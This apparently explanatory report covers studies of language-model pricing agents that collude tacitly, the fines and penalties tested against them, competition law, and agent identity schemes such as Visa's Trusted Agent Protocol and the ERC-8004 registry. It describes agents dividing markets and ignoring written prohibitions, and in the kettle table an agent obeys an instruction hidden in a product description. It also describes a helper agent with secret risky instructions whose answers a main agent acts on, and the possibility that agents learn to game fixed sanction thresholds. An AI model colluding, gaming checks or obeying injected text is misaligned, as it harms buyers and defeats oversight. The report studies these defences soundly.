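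A firm starts in good standing, and its first sanction is a warning, which costs nothing. If signs of collusion persist, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, which can rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last sanction is suspension, which stops the firm from producing for a period such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can recover by spreading its production across both products. After two good rounds, it earns a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level, and further good behaviour restores its standing. In every round, each firm reads a notice giving its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

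Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

Here p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, and S is what the sanction costs. Dividing the market perfectly earns each firm about $356 more per round than competing. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 costs $630, so it deters a firm that expects to be fined at least 56% of the time. A 100% fine lowers that threshold to about 20%.

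### Less market division, but perhaps not lower prices

The researchers compared each run with competition and gave it a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised and how much more one firm dominated each product. Competing firms already put 64% of their output into their cheaper product. The paper's thresholds for specialisation are about 67% for tier 2, 74% for tier 3 and 84% for tier 4, "severe" collusion.

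| Condition | Mean tier | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 11% | 18% | 21% | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 11% | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| Public rules with sanctions | 1.82 | 48% | 28% | 19% | 6% |

The written prohibition made little difference on average. It lowered the Grok pair's mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the GPT-5 Mini pair's from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings, but the threat of sanctions alone was seldom enough. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

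The tiers measure market division, which does not always mean high prices. In the 2024 experiment, firms often ended up making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This split would count as tier 4, but it puts 85 units of each product on the market, which lowers the price to $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.33. Making firms diversify can also be wasteful, because each firm then makes more of the product that costs it an extra $10 a unit.

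The paper's profit figures don't show how much buyers were overcharged either. It reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 without rules and 22.1 with sanctions. These numbers match a comparison of a whole run's profit with the competitive profit from a single round. One of the published notices comes from round 25, so the runs lasted at least 25 rounds. The firms without rules therefore earned at most about 11% more than they would have under competition, and less if the runs were longer. The sanctions clearly reduced market division, but their benefit to buyers is unknown.

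It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the fines. Firms received notices in every round with the instruction to "diversify across commodities", and the researchers did not test the fines and notices separately.

### A penalty hidden from the agents

Using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller pricing game, Garra compared fines the sellers were not told about with two other remedies, a warning in the prompt and a third seller.

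The penalty follows an idea from the economist Joseph Harrington. In his model of a cartel facing a competition authority, a fixed fine does not change the price the cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. In each period, Garra's software subtracts from a seller's profit

penalty = φ × X

where φ is the probability that the regulator detects the overcharge, and X is the damage the seller has built up. The probability is

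φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × (average collusion index over 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × (rise in the index since the last period).

The expressions in brackets count as zero when they are negative, and φ cannot exceed 1. There is no penalty in the first 24 periods. The damage is

X = 0.9 × (X in the last period) + 0.15 × (price − 1.473) × units sold.

The competitive price is $1.473, and a seller that charges less adds no damage. Old damage shrinks by 10% each period, so a short price rise costs the seller much less than a long one. The software subtracts the expected penalty every time instead of imposing a random fine, which makes the results less noisy. The agents see their reduced profit but not the formula.

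The table applies the formula to two sellers that both hold the same price for a long time.

| Price | Profit before penalty | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 (competitive) | $22.29 | $0.00 | $22.29 |
| $1.65 | $28.93 | $2.05 | $26.88 |
| $1.925 (monopoly) | $33.75 | $16.33 | $17.42 |

The penalty makes charging the monopoly price less profitable than competing. But two sellers that both charged about $1.65 would still earn roughly 20% more than under competition, so the formula doesn't remove the incentive for milder collusion.

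### What the three remedies did

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to intervention or penalties. The third seller was a simple program that chose a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 each period. Its presence lowers the competitive price for the two language-model sellers to about $1.39 and their monopoly price to $1.56, so Garra used these figures to calculate the collusion index for that condition. The table shows the results with the profitability prompt, which led to the higher prices.

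| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

With the undercutting prompt, the average index was already below zero without any remedy, so there was no overcharge to correct.

Under expected damages, the agents charged much less than the $1.65 that would have been best for them as a pair, possibly because their profit at high prices shrank as the damage built up and they moved away from those prices without knowing why. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Some plans still described "stable coordination" around $1.47, which was almost exactly the competitive price. An investigator who read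 only the plans might have suspected a cartel even though the agents were not overcharging anyone.

The third seller had the largest effect, perhaps too large, because the other two sellers charged less than the competitive price and gave up profit they could have earned without colluding. Adding a seller does not always lower prices this much. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, three patient language-model agents charged the full monopoly price. Garra's third seller ignored its rivals' prices, so they could neither threaten it nor persuade it to raise its price along with theirs. A regulator would have trouble copying this remedy, since someone would have to run a real business that ignores its rivals' prices.

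These results are exploratory, because there were only seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy, all with one model, and Garra chose the strength of the penalty by hand. The reported tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, but they don't compare any remedy with having none. Three runs were still above the competitive price under expected damages and six under the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

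Only the third seller seems to have made the agents write much less about price wars in their plans. Garra also reports a reduction with the warning and with damages, but that comparison uses totals from different numbers of runs. The 1,610 sentences without a remedy appear to come from 42 runs, and the 503 with the warning, 670 with damages and 160 with the third seller from 14 runs each. Per run, that is about 38 sentences without a remedy, 36 with the warning, 48 with damages and 11 with the third seller.

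### Why prohibitions did less than changes in payoff

An agent can obey a ban on high prices only if it knows which prices are too high. The agents in Garra's market could not calculate the competitive price, so an agent that read the warning had no reliable way to tell whether $1.58 was acceptable. A penalty doesn't require this knowledge, because it lowers the profit the agent is already trying to raise.

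The written prohibition in the production market barred firms from specialising but also required them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, even though specialising together was more profitable. The record of past profits grew with every round while the prohibition stayed the same. This may explain why agents ignored the prohibition, but the researchers did not test this.

Garra's warning seems to have worked better than that prohibition, but the models and markets were different. The distinction between words and payoffs is also not absolute, because the warning mentioned penalties, and an agent that believed it would expect to earn less from colluding.

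Prohibitions should work better against explicit collusion, because an agent that proposes a minimum price in an email can recognise that it is colluding. Newer models may also be more likely to comply. In the Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, although nobody was punishing cartels. The two simulations support only the narrower conclusion that several older models with a profit goal responded more reliably to lost profit than to a rule against high prices or market division.

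### When a few human sellers restore competition

A new competitor could also be a person. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied mathematically what happens when most sellers use AI agents but some set prices by hand.

In the model, N sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. Prices range from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets the whole sale. The agents begin in an equilibrium of the repeated game, so none could earn more by changing its strategy alone. Their price can be as high as 1. One seller then defects by replacing its agent with a person who follows a no-regret strategy. In the long run, this person earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rivals. Someone who keeps trying prices and returns to those that sold well might come close to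 that result.

Suppose ten agents all charge 1 and share the sales, so each earns 0.1 a round. They all threaten to charge 0.1 for good if anyone undercuts them. The threat is just strong enough to deter a seller that plans ahead, since after undercutting it could earn at most just under 0.1 a round. But a human seller looking for a better price undercuts them anyway, and the market price drops to about 0.1.

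Other threats could keep the price higher, but not by much when there are many sellers. An ordinary seller earns little in such a market, because the N sellers' profits add up to at most 1. It must also expect to earn little after switching to a no-regret strategy, or it would have switched already. A no-regret seller can earn a good profit by undercutting its rivals whenever their prices are high, so prices must be low most of the time.

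Collina and colleagues show that the price after one defection is at most of the order of

(1 + ln N) / N

where ln is the natural logarithm. They construct cases in which the price stays at about this level, 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.056 with a hundred. Their proof rules out prices above roughly 0.63 with ten sellers and 0.12 with a hundred. A single person therefore makes a great difference in a large market but may leave prices high in a small one.

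This result holds only if the defector earned no more than the median seller. If the most profitable seller defects, the price can stay near 1, because the agents may have aimed their threats at the other sellers. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might do better to audit less profitable sellers instead of looking only at the most profitable ones.

The result also depends on the agents keeping their old strategies. If they know about the person and can settle into a new equilibrium, the price can stay near 1 with any number of sellers. Language-model agents might well adapt in this way because they read recent prices before each decision. However, the theorem shows only that high prices are possible.

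Several defectors provide a stronger guarantee. With M of them, the price is at most about

M / e^(M−1)

which is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. This limit applies whatever the agents do and however much the defectors earned before. Five people who set prices independently would thus keep prices low even among agents that adapt.

Real people may not behave like the defectors in the model. The two petrol station owners in the earlier example set their prices by hand and still colluded. Human sellers help buyers only by being willing to undercut their rivals, and a program equally willing to do so would help just as much. The model also leaves out differences between products, which give real customers a reason to stay with a more expensive seller.

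### What competition law reaches now

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law in the United Kingdom. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) explains that firms clearly break the law if they agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement.

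Firms can also break the law without contacting each other if they exchange confidential information through a shared pricing service. A firm may be liable even if it never sees its rival's data, provided it could reasonably expect the service's recommendations to use that data. Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion* reports that the CMA opened an investigation into whether hotel chains shared sensitive information through a data analytics company.

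The UK's main prohibition on collusion, Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, applies only if firms have an agreement or a "concerted practice", which is a looser form of coordination. Article 101 in the EU has the same requirement. The UK prohibition may therefore not cover algorithms that simply react to each other's prices. However, the CMA can also open a market investigation, which may let it remedy coordination without proving that the firms had any understanding. A market investigation is therefore much better suited to tacit collusion than a fine for breaking the law.

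In the United States, the best-known case about shared data concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice alleged that the software let landlords compete less and charge tenants more. The department has since reached a settlement, which the chair of Australia's competition authority cites in *AI Bots Could Collude to Fix Prices and Harm Consumers*. A commentator in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Raises Alarm Bells for Antitrust Regulators* explains that lawsuits of this kind concern a "hub and spokes" arrangement, in which the software company is the hub and the landlords pass data through it without contacting one another. A settlement is not a court ruling that the software was illegal, and the case gives little guidance on agents that see only public prices.

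Some lawyers would apply the law more broadly. According to MLex (2026), a speaker named Walters argued at an antitrust forum in Washington in March that an algorithm serving a single firm can create legal risk if it stabilises prices. This is a view about where the law may go, and such a law would cover many of the simulated pricing agents.

A second British paper, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), deals mainly with agents that serve or sell to the public. It describes most AI that consumers use as a tool that supports their decisions but leaves them to act. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) notes that the CMA has also warned of "agentic collusion", in which systems that firms run independently reduce competition unintentionally. Consumer law applies if a single firm's agent misleads or pressures customers, even if no one intended it to and the firm has no agreement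 with others. It does not forbid a high price that the firm states honestly. On October 30, the CMA and three other British regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to AI agents.

The CMA advises firms that use language models for pricing to test their prompts and consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. This takes little effort and may help show that a firm did not intend to collude. But a rule in the prompt was the weakest remedy in both simulations, so a firm should not rely on it to keep prices competitive.

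### Innocent price rises and ways around the rules

Garra's regulator knows the exact competitive price. A real regulator can usually see posted prices, and a marketplace can also see sales, but neither sees the costs needed to calculate that price. An authority can demand firms' records during an investigation, but can hardly do so every time an agent changes a price.

A regulator that relies on an outdated estimate can punish innocent sellers. Suppose the cost of each unit in Garra's market rises from $1.00 to $1.20, which raises the competitive price from $1.473 to about $1.65. If the regulator has not noticed the higher cost, it treats the new price as an overcharge, and each seller eventually pays $2.05 a period, about a tenth of its profit. Two colluding sellers that charged $1.65 at the old cost would pay the same penalty. The formula also raises the chance of detection whenever prices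 go up, so honest sellers would pay a little more just as their costs rose.

Similar mistakes can occur with the sanctions in the production market. If each firm's costs were $30 for one product and $60 for the other, competition alone would lead it to put 91% of its output into the product that costs less to make. Thresholds based on the original costs would class this as severe collusion. A shortage of a shared ingredient could also make both firms cut production at once, which is another sign of collusion used by the detector.

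Looser thresholds protect more innocent firms but are easier to exploit. The public rules allow a firm to recover once neither firm dominates a product too strongly. A split of 76% to 24% passes that test despite still counting as tier 3, though the separate check on specialisation might catch it. The software also rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the coordination had not lasted enough consecutive rounds, so a firm that knew this rule could presumably compete for one round and then collude again. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, but nobody has tested whether agents would do so over a longer period, or if they could read the full rulebook.

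A regulator could use these measures to decide whom to investigate and, before fining a firm, give it a chance to show that its costs had risen. The CMA already treats its automated screening as one part of the evidence, not a substitute for legal and economic analysis. An investigator could also run a firm's actual agent in a simulated market where the competitive price is known. That would show whether the agent tends to keep prices high, though not whether it had done so in the real market.

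Fines and suspensions also have to reach the firm behind the agent. Without a record of who owns each agent, a suspended seller could open a new account with a clean history.

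## Verifying who an agent is, and what that prevents

A marketplace can keep out a suspended seller only if it can verify who is behind a new account. Shops also want to verify who is behind the agents that buy from them. Visa's *From bot to buyer* explains that agents' purchases often show the patterns that older fraud systems block, so a shop that can't recognise honest agents may turn away paying customers.

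Visa and the internet company Cloudflare announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which is meant to verify who an agent is, on October 14, 2025. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, a vendor's guide, lists twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe, but the list does not show how many purchases use the protocol. In late November 2026, Visa still offered it to merchants and independent developers through its developer page, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*.

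### From a checked person to a signed request

Verifying an agent starts with checking the people behind it. A bank already knows who its cardholder is, and Visa keeps a registry of the agents it has approved. An agent's developer and its principal are usually different parties. If someone shops through ChatGPT, the developer is OpenAI and the principal is the shopper. A shop that loses money may need to identify both.

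The developer also creates a matching pair of very long numbers, called the private key and the public key. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the private key produced a signature, but nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Cloudflare prefers this method to the older one of reading the name and internet address that come with a request, because a bot can fake both.

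A key alone proves only that the same party signed two messages. A credential ties the key to a party that someone has checked. Visa's scheme does this with an entry in a directory. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants, or the companies that handle their web traffic, check each signature against Visa's directory of approved agents. Mastercard has a similar scheme, Agent Pay, with its own directory.

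The agent then signs each request it sends to a shop. In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature covers the shop's web address, the page, the key's identifier, the start and end of the hour in which the signature is valid, a nonce (a string that the agent uses only once), and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. According to Visa, the signed information also includes the agent's intent and data that help the merchant recognise the consumer.

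A merchant can leave the checking to Cloudflare, which does it in seven steps. It confirms that the request has a signature, finds the public key, compares the current time with the two times in the request, rejects any nonce it has seen recently and checks the tag. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed the shop's address or the tag since the agent signed, this test fails. (The sample request has a general tag instead of the browsing tag that Cloudflare is supposed to look for, so by Lohe and Allen's own description it should fail too.)

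A signature shows who sent a request, but not what the shopper permitted. A spending mandate is a signed record of that permission, which can specify details such as a product, a maximum price and an expiry date. Payment software outside the model checks each payment against the mandate, so the spending limit is a structural safeguard. The agent, the shop and the bank may use software from different companies, so they need a common format for these records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a payment framework that extends existing standards for communication between agents and tools. Version 0.1, the first on its roadmap, covers "pull" payments, such as card payments, in which the seller collects the money from the buyer's account.

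The last part is revocation, in which the directory withdraws the public key that matches a stolen private key. Eco claims this can happen within minutes. But Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has already fetched, and its seven steps do not include fetching the key again for each request. Cloudflare could therefore keep accepting a thief's requests until it refreshes its copy. The one-hour limit on signatures doesn't prevent this, because the thief can make new signatures.

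### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Nadia asks her agent to buy a kettle for no more than $60 by Friday, and she signs a mandate with those terms. The agent visits a shop and signs a browsing request. Cloudflare finds the agent's key in Visa's directory, and the shop shows its prices. The agent picks a kettle for $48 and signs a second request with the paying tag. Payment software checks the price against the $60 limit, and Nadia's bank pays. The shop now has a record that links the purchase to an approved agent and to her card.

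The table changes one thing at a time in this invented example.

| What goes wrong | Do the checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| A bot uses the agent's name | Yes, because it doesn't have the private key |
| A bot copies the agent's paying request and sends it again | Yes, because Cloudflare has already seen the nonce |
| The agent tries to pay $75 | Yes, because the price exceeds the mandate |
| The kettle has thousands of invented reviews | No |
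| The agent obeys an instruction hidden in the product description | No |
| The agent takes the first offer, and another shop sells the kettle for $39 | No |
| The shops' pricing agents keep the price at $48 when competition would bring it to $40 | No |

In the last four cases, every signature is valid, because the agent chose the kettle and Nadia allowed it to spend $48. Cloudflare's checks don't cover the price, whether the listing is true or why the agent chose the product. The models that bought the $6 candle with 39,000 invented reviews could have signed all of those purchases.

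The mandate limits Nadia's loss to $60. But a seller that can read that limit has a reason to charge her $59, so payment software should show the seller only that the price is acceptable.

Another limit of the Trusted Agent Protocol is that it identifies the buyer's agent to the shop but not the shop to the buyer. In Guardio's tests, Perplexity's browser agent sometimes bought an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site, and the agent's signature would not have prevented that. Because the signature covers the shop's address, the fake site could not pass the agent's request on to the real Walmart, but it could still take the order.

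### What verification does prevent

Even an agent with excellent judgement can't tell a customer from someone who has copied the customer's name. In the office trials, people who copied an employee's Slack profile got an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5. If the agent's software had accepted staff orders only when signed with the employee's key, the copied name and photograph would have been useless.

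Verification also makes Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, more expensive. If a marketplace allows one review per account and an account costs a cent, fifty fake reviews cost 50 cents. If it instead allows one review per verified company and registering a company costs $100, they cost $5,000. A seller could still pay real people to lend their names, so verification limits these attacks but doesn't end them. The marketplace also has to count principals rather than keys, because one person can create a million keys in an afternoon.

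The other major benefit is that someone can trace a loss to the party that should bear it, although contracts still decide who pays. If Nadia's agent paid $75, she could use the mandate as evidence that she had not allowed it. If she paid $48 for a kettle with invented reviews, the records would count against a claim that the purchase was unauthorised, but she could pursue the seller, whose identity had been verified.

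These are strong reasons to verify agents even if the agents choose badly, but they hold only if someone checks the principal. A large public registry shows the effects of omitting this check.

### A registry of agents that nobody checks

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. This rule applies to accounts, not people, so an owner can rate their own agent from another account. A registered identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so someone could presumably buy a well-rated identity and use its history to gain trust.

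Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
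| Ratings flagged as Sybil feedback | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

To find fake feedback, the researchers looked up which account first sent each reviewer coins, which new accounts on these blockchains need to pay transaction fees. They then looked up which account had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, including reviewers on different blockchains.

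A shared funder suggests a Sybil attack but doesn't prove one. A company might fund accounts for fifty real customers, and strangers who buy their first coins from the same exchange might share a funder. The researchers excluded automated contracts as funders, but this would not exclude an exchange that pays its customers from an ordinary account. The percentages in the table may therefore be too high.

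The behaviour of some groups is hard to explain innocently, though. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings there. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts never made another transaction. The accounts received their coins through a contract, so the funding rule may have missed them, and the flagged share could be too low for that reason.

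Some of the flagged ratings were unfavorable. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, the researchers compared scores with and without the flagged ones. Flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. Some groups may have been filling the registry automatically rather than promoting particular agents.

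Raising or ruining a score costs almost nothing. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average of the ratings a user selects, and a rating can be almost any number. To move an average to a chosen target, an attacker needs one rating of

(n + 1) × target − n × current average

where n is the number of existing ratings. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

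Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this trick, but an attacker could then post several perfect ratings. The number needed is

n × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

rounded up. An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 perfect ratings to reach 90. At the typical cost of $0.0027 per rating on Base, that comes to about five cents. The typical agent needs only one. By comparison, the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70.

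Xiong and colleagues suggest using the median rating, which a single extreme number cannot shift much. But the median protects a score only if most of the ratings are honest. On Base, where 93% of ratings were flagged, it would often reflect the fake ratings. The researchers also suggest limiting the influence of each principal, or of each group of accounts with a common funder, which addresses the problem more directly.

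### A payment proof that nobody checks

A reviewer can add evidence of a payment to a rating. Genuine customers should find this easier than fake ones, so one would expect fewer flags among ratings with evidence. On Base there was no difference. Xiong and colleagues flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that declared a payment proof, or 92.6%, and 92.6% of the ratings with no evidence of any interaction. (The exact match is probably luck. Reviewers on Base posted 40 ratings each on average, so the 770 ratings don't represent 770 separate reviewers.)

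The researchers explain that the proof of payment is only a claim in a file that the reviewer writes and that the registry does not check it, so a fake reviewer can enter anything. The text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard leaves payments outside the protocol and mentions payment proofs only as something that can enrich feedback.

That weakness exists, but these proofs are useless mainly because nobody can tell which agent a payment was for. Of the 770 ratings, 669 gave the unique number of a payment made through x402, a protocol for small payments over the web. The researchers traced 668 of these to real payments into a single account, a shared escrow that holds customers' money until a job is finished. So most of the reviewers who declared a proof had not invented the payment. But the transfer into the escrow has no job number, and the addresses the escrow later pays never match the payment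 addresses that agents list in the registry.

A useful proof would have to show that the payment exists, that it went to the rated agent before the review, and that the payer and the agent belong to different principals. The first two conditions can be checked automatically. Xiong and colleagues recommend confirming a payment to the rated agent's registered address, but that test would currently reject every payment made through the escrow, including those from honest customers, because of the mismatch.

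Without the third check, a seller could pass the other two by paying itself. Suppose it opens 100 accounts, uses each one to buy its own $1 service, and loses 5% in fees. Each verified proof of payment then costs it five cents. Because the payments are real, payment records alone cannot reveal the scheme, and someone also has to know who owns the accounts at both ends.

Few reviewers seem to have paid for anything. Only 6.2% of those on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other 94.9% of ratings give a buyer no evidence of a purchase, but they are not necessarily fake, since a reviewer could have paid in another way or tried a free service.

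### Deceptive sellers with many names

The registry study shows how easily fake identities can multiply, but not whether they mislead agents into buying anything. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models. The number of sellers controlled by a single dishonest principal varied between zero, three, six and nine. This principal sold only cars in poor condition and described them as better, varying the writing style so that the listings did not look alike.

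A car's value to the buyer was its quality, from 0.1 to 1, times $50,000. A buyer who paid $42,500 for a car described as mint but in poor condition received $5,000 of value and lost $37,500. After each purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation was the share of favourable votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the dishonest identities fell below 0.3, the principal dropped that identity and opened a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

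With three fake sellers, the dishonest principal took less than 5% of sellers' revenue. With nine, it controlled 75% of the sellers but took only 10% to 17% of the revenue, depending on whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud without any identity verification. Trade still fell, from about ten bids a round with three fake sellers to six with nine. Some of this fall is unsurprising, since only three sellers still offered honestly described cars.

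Honest sellers had almost perfect reputation scores, while fake sellers' scores fell to 0.4 or 0.5, but buyers did not use this gap consistently. Karten and colleagues then prompted buyers to watch for false descriptions and to compare the price, the description and the seller's reputation. With six fake sellers and Gemini buyers, this cut the fake sellers' share of revenue by about 30% without much loss of trade. Each condition had only three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

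They also trained a small model as a cautious buyer. It recognised 92% of the fake sellers, up from 88% before training, so it already had most of this skill.

The experiment did not test identity verification, but its rules suggest where verification would help. The dishonest principal could always replace a name that had a low score with a new one that started at 0.8. A marketplace that knew which principal was behind each name could carry the old score over to the new name. Without that knowledge, it could start all new sellers at a much lower score, but honest newcomers would then struggle to make their first sale. Even with verification, buyers would still need to be cautious, because a seller's first dishonest sale comes before any bad votes.

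### When a trusted name makes an agent less careful

A verified name could also do harm if an agent gives it too much weight. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested how names affect an agent that assigns work to four helper agents. The tasks were computer jobs, such as freeing disk space, rather than commercial ones, and one helper had secret instructions to do something risky. The main agent saw a label for each helper that could show its model, its tier (expensive or cheap) or whether it came from the same company's family of models as the main agent.

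The main agent obtained the risky helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. When another helper contradicted the risky answer, the main agent still acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software.

Part of the jump from 25.9% to 74.6% may come from differences between the models behind the labels, although Mao and colleagues attribute the changes to the labels themselves. In the paper's own examples, the models change along with the labels. Each of the 30 scenarios has 63 tasks, which is the number of combinations of seven ways of showing identities, three kinds of risky instruction and three rules about consulting helpers. This leaves no tasks for pairing every label with every set of models.

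To test remedies, the researchers either hid the helpers' identities or certified that they were genuine. They did this in three programs for running agents, with a single model, MiniMax-M3, as the main agent. The table shows final harm, a score for the damage left at the end of a task.

| Program | Normal labels | Identities hidden | Identities certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
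| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Certification raised final harm in all three programs, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues suggest that a certificate makes a label more credible without making the helper safer. This fits the set-up, in which the certificate verifies a helper's identity but not the secret instructions that make it dangerous. Similarly, verifying a shop's signature does not show that its reviews are genuine.

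The researchers scored eight kinds of failure in each of the three programs. Hiding identities improved 20 of the 24 results, including how often the main agent missed a risk, but final harm rose slightly in two of the programs. Certification improved 11 results, worsened 12 and left one unchanged. Because these results come from only one model, they are a reason to test certificates on shopping agents rather than abandon them.

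In the ACES mock shop, an "Overall Pick" label attached at random greatly increased a product's sales. A "verified seller" badge might have a similar effect, since an agent could read "verified" as a comment on the goods. The payment software could avoid this by checking signatures and removing unverified sellers before the model sees the offers, so that no badge is needed. The model might still need the sellers' names, since a shop's record of refunds and repairs is a good reason to prefer it. Nobody has tested this arrangement on shopping agents.

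### Could known identities help a cartel?

The facts that let a marketplace punish a dishonest seller might also let a cartel punish a member that cuts its price. This is an inference from the theory of repeated games, not an experimental result.

A cartel needs to notice a price cut and know who made it. In the example of the two cafés, high prices were harder to sustain when a rival missed some of the cuts. A seller with many unverified accounts can make its cuts hard to trace by keeping its best-known account at the agreed price and selling for less through another. The other members see a cheap newcomer but don't know whom to threaten. If a public credential shows that both accounts have the same owner, the members know which seller made the cut.

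Verification would add little where sellers post prices under well-known names, because rivals can already see who has cut a price. It would matter more in wholesale markets with private discounts, or on platforms with hundreds of small accounts.

Verification would also help investigators by showing which firm's agent proposed a minimum price. Because the same information could help firms collude, it matters who can see it. A marketplace could give owners' names to the authorities and to customers with a complaint, while showing rivals only an account number. But in many consumer markets the law requires online sellers to identify themselves to buyers, so a rival could learn who was behind a low-priced account by ordering from it.
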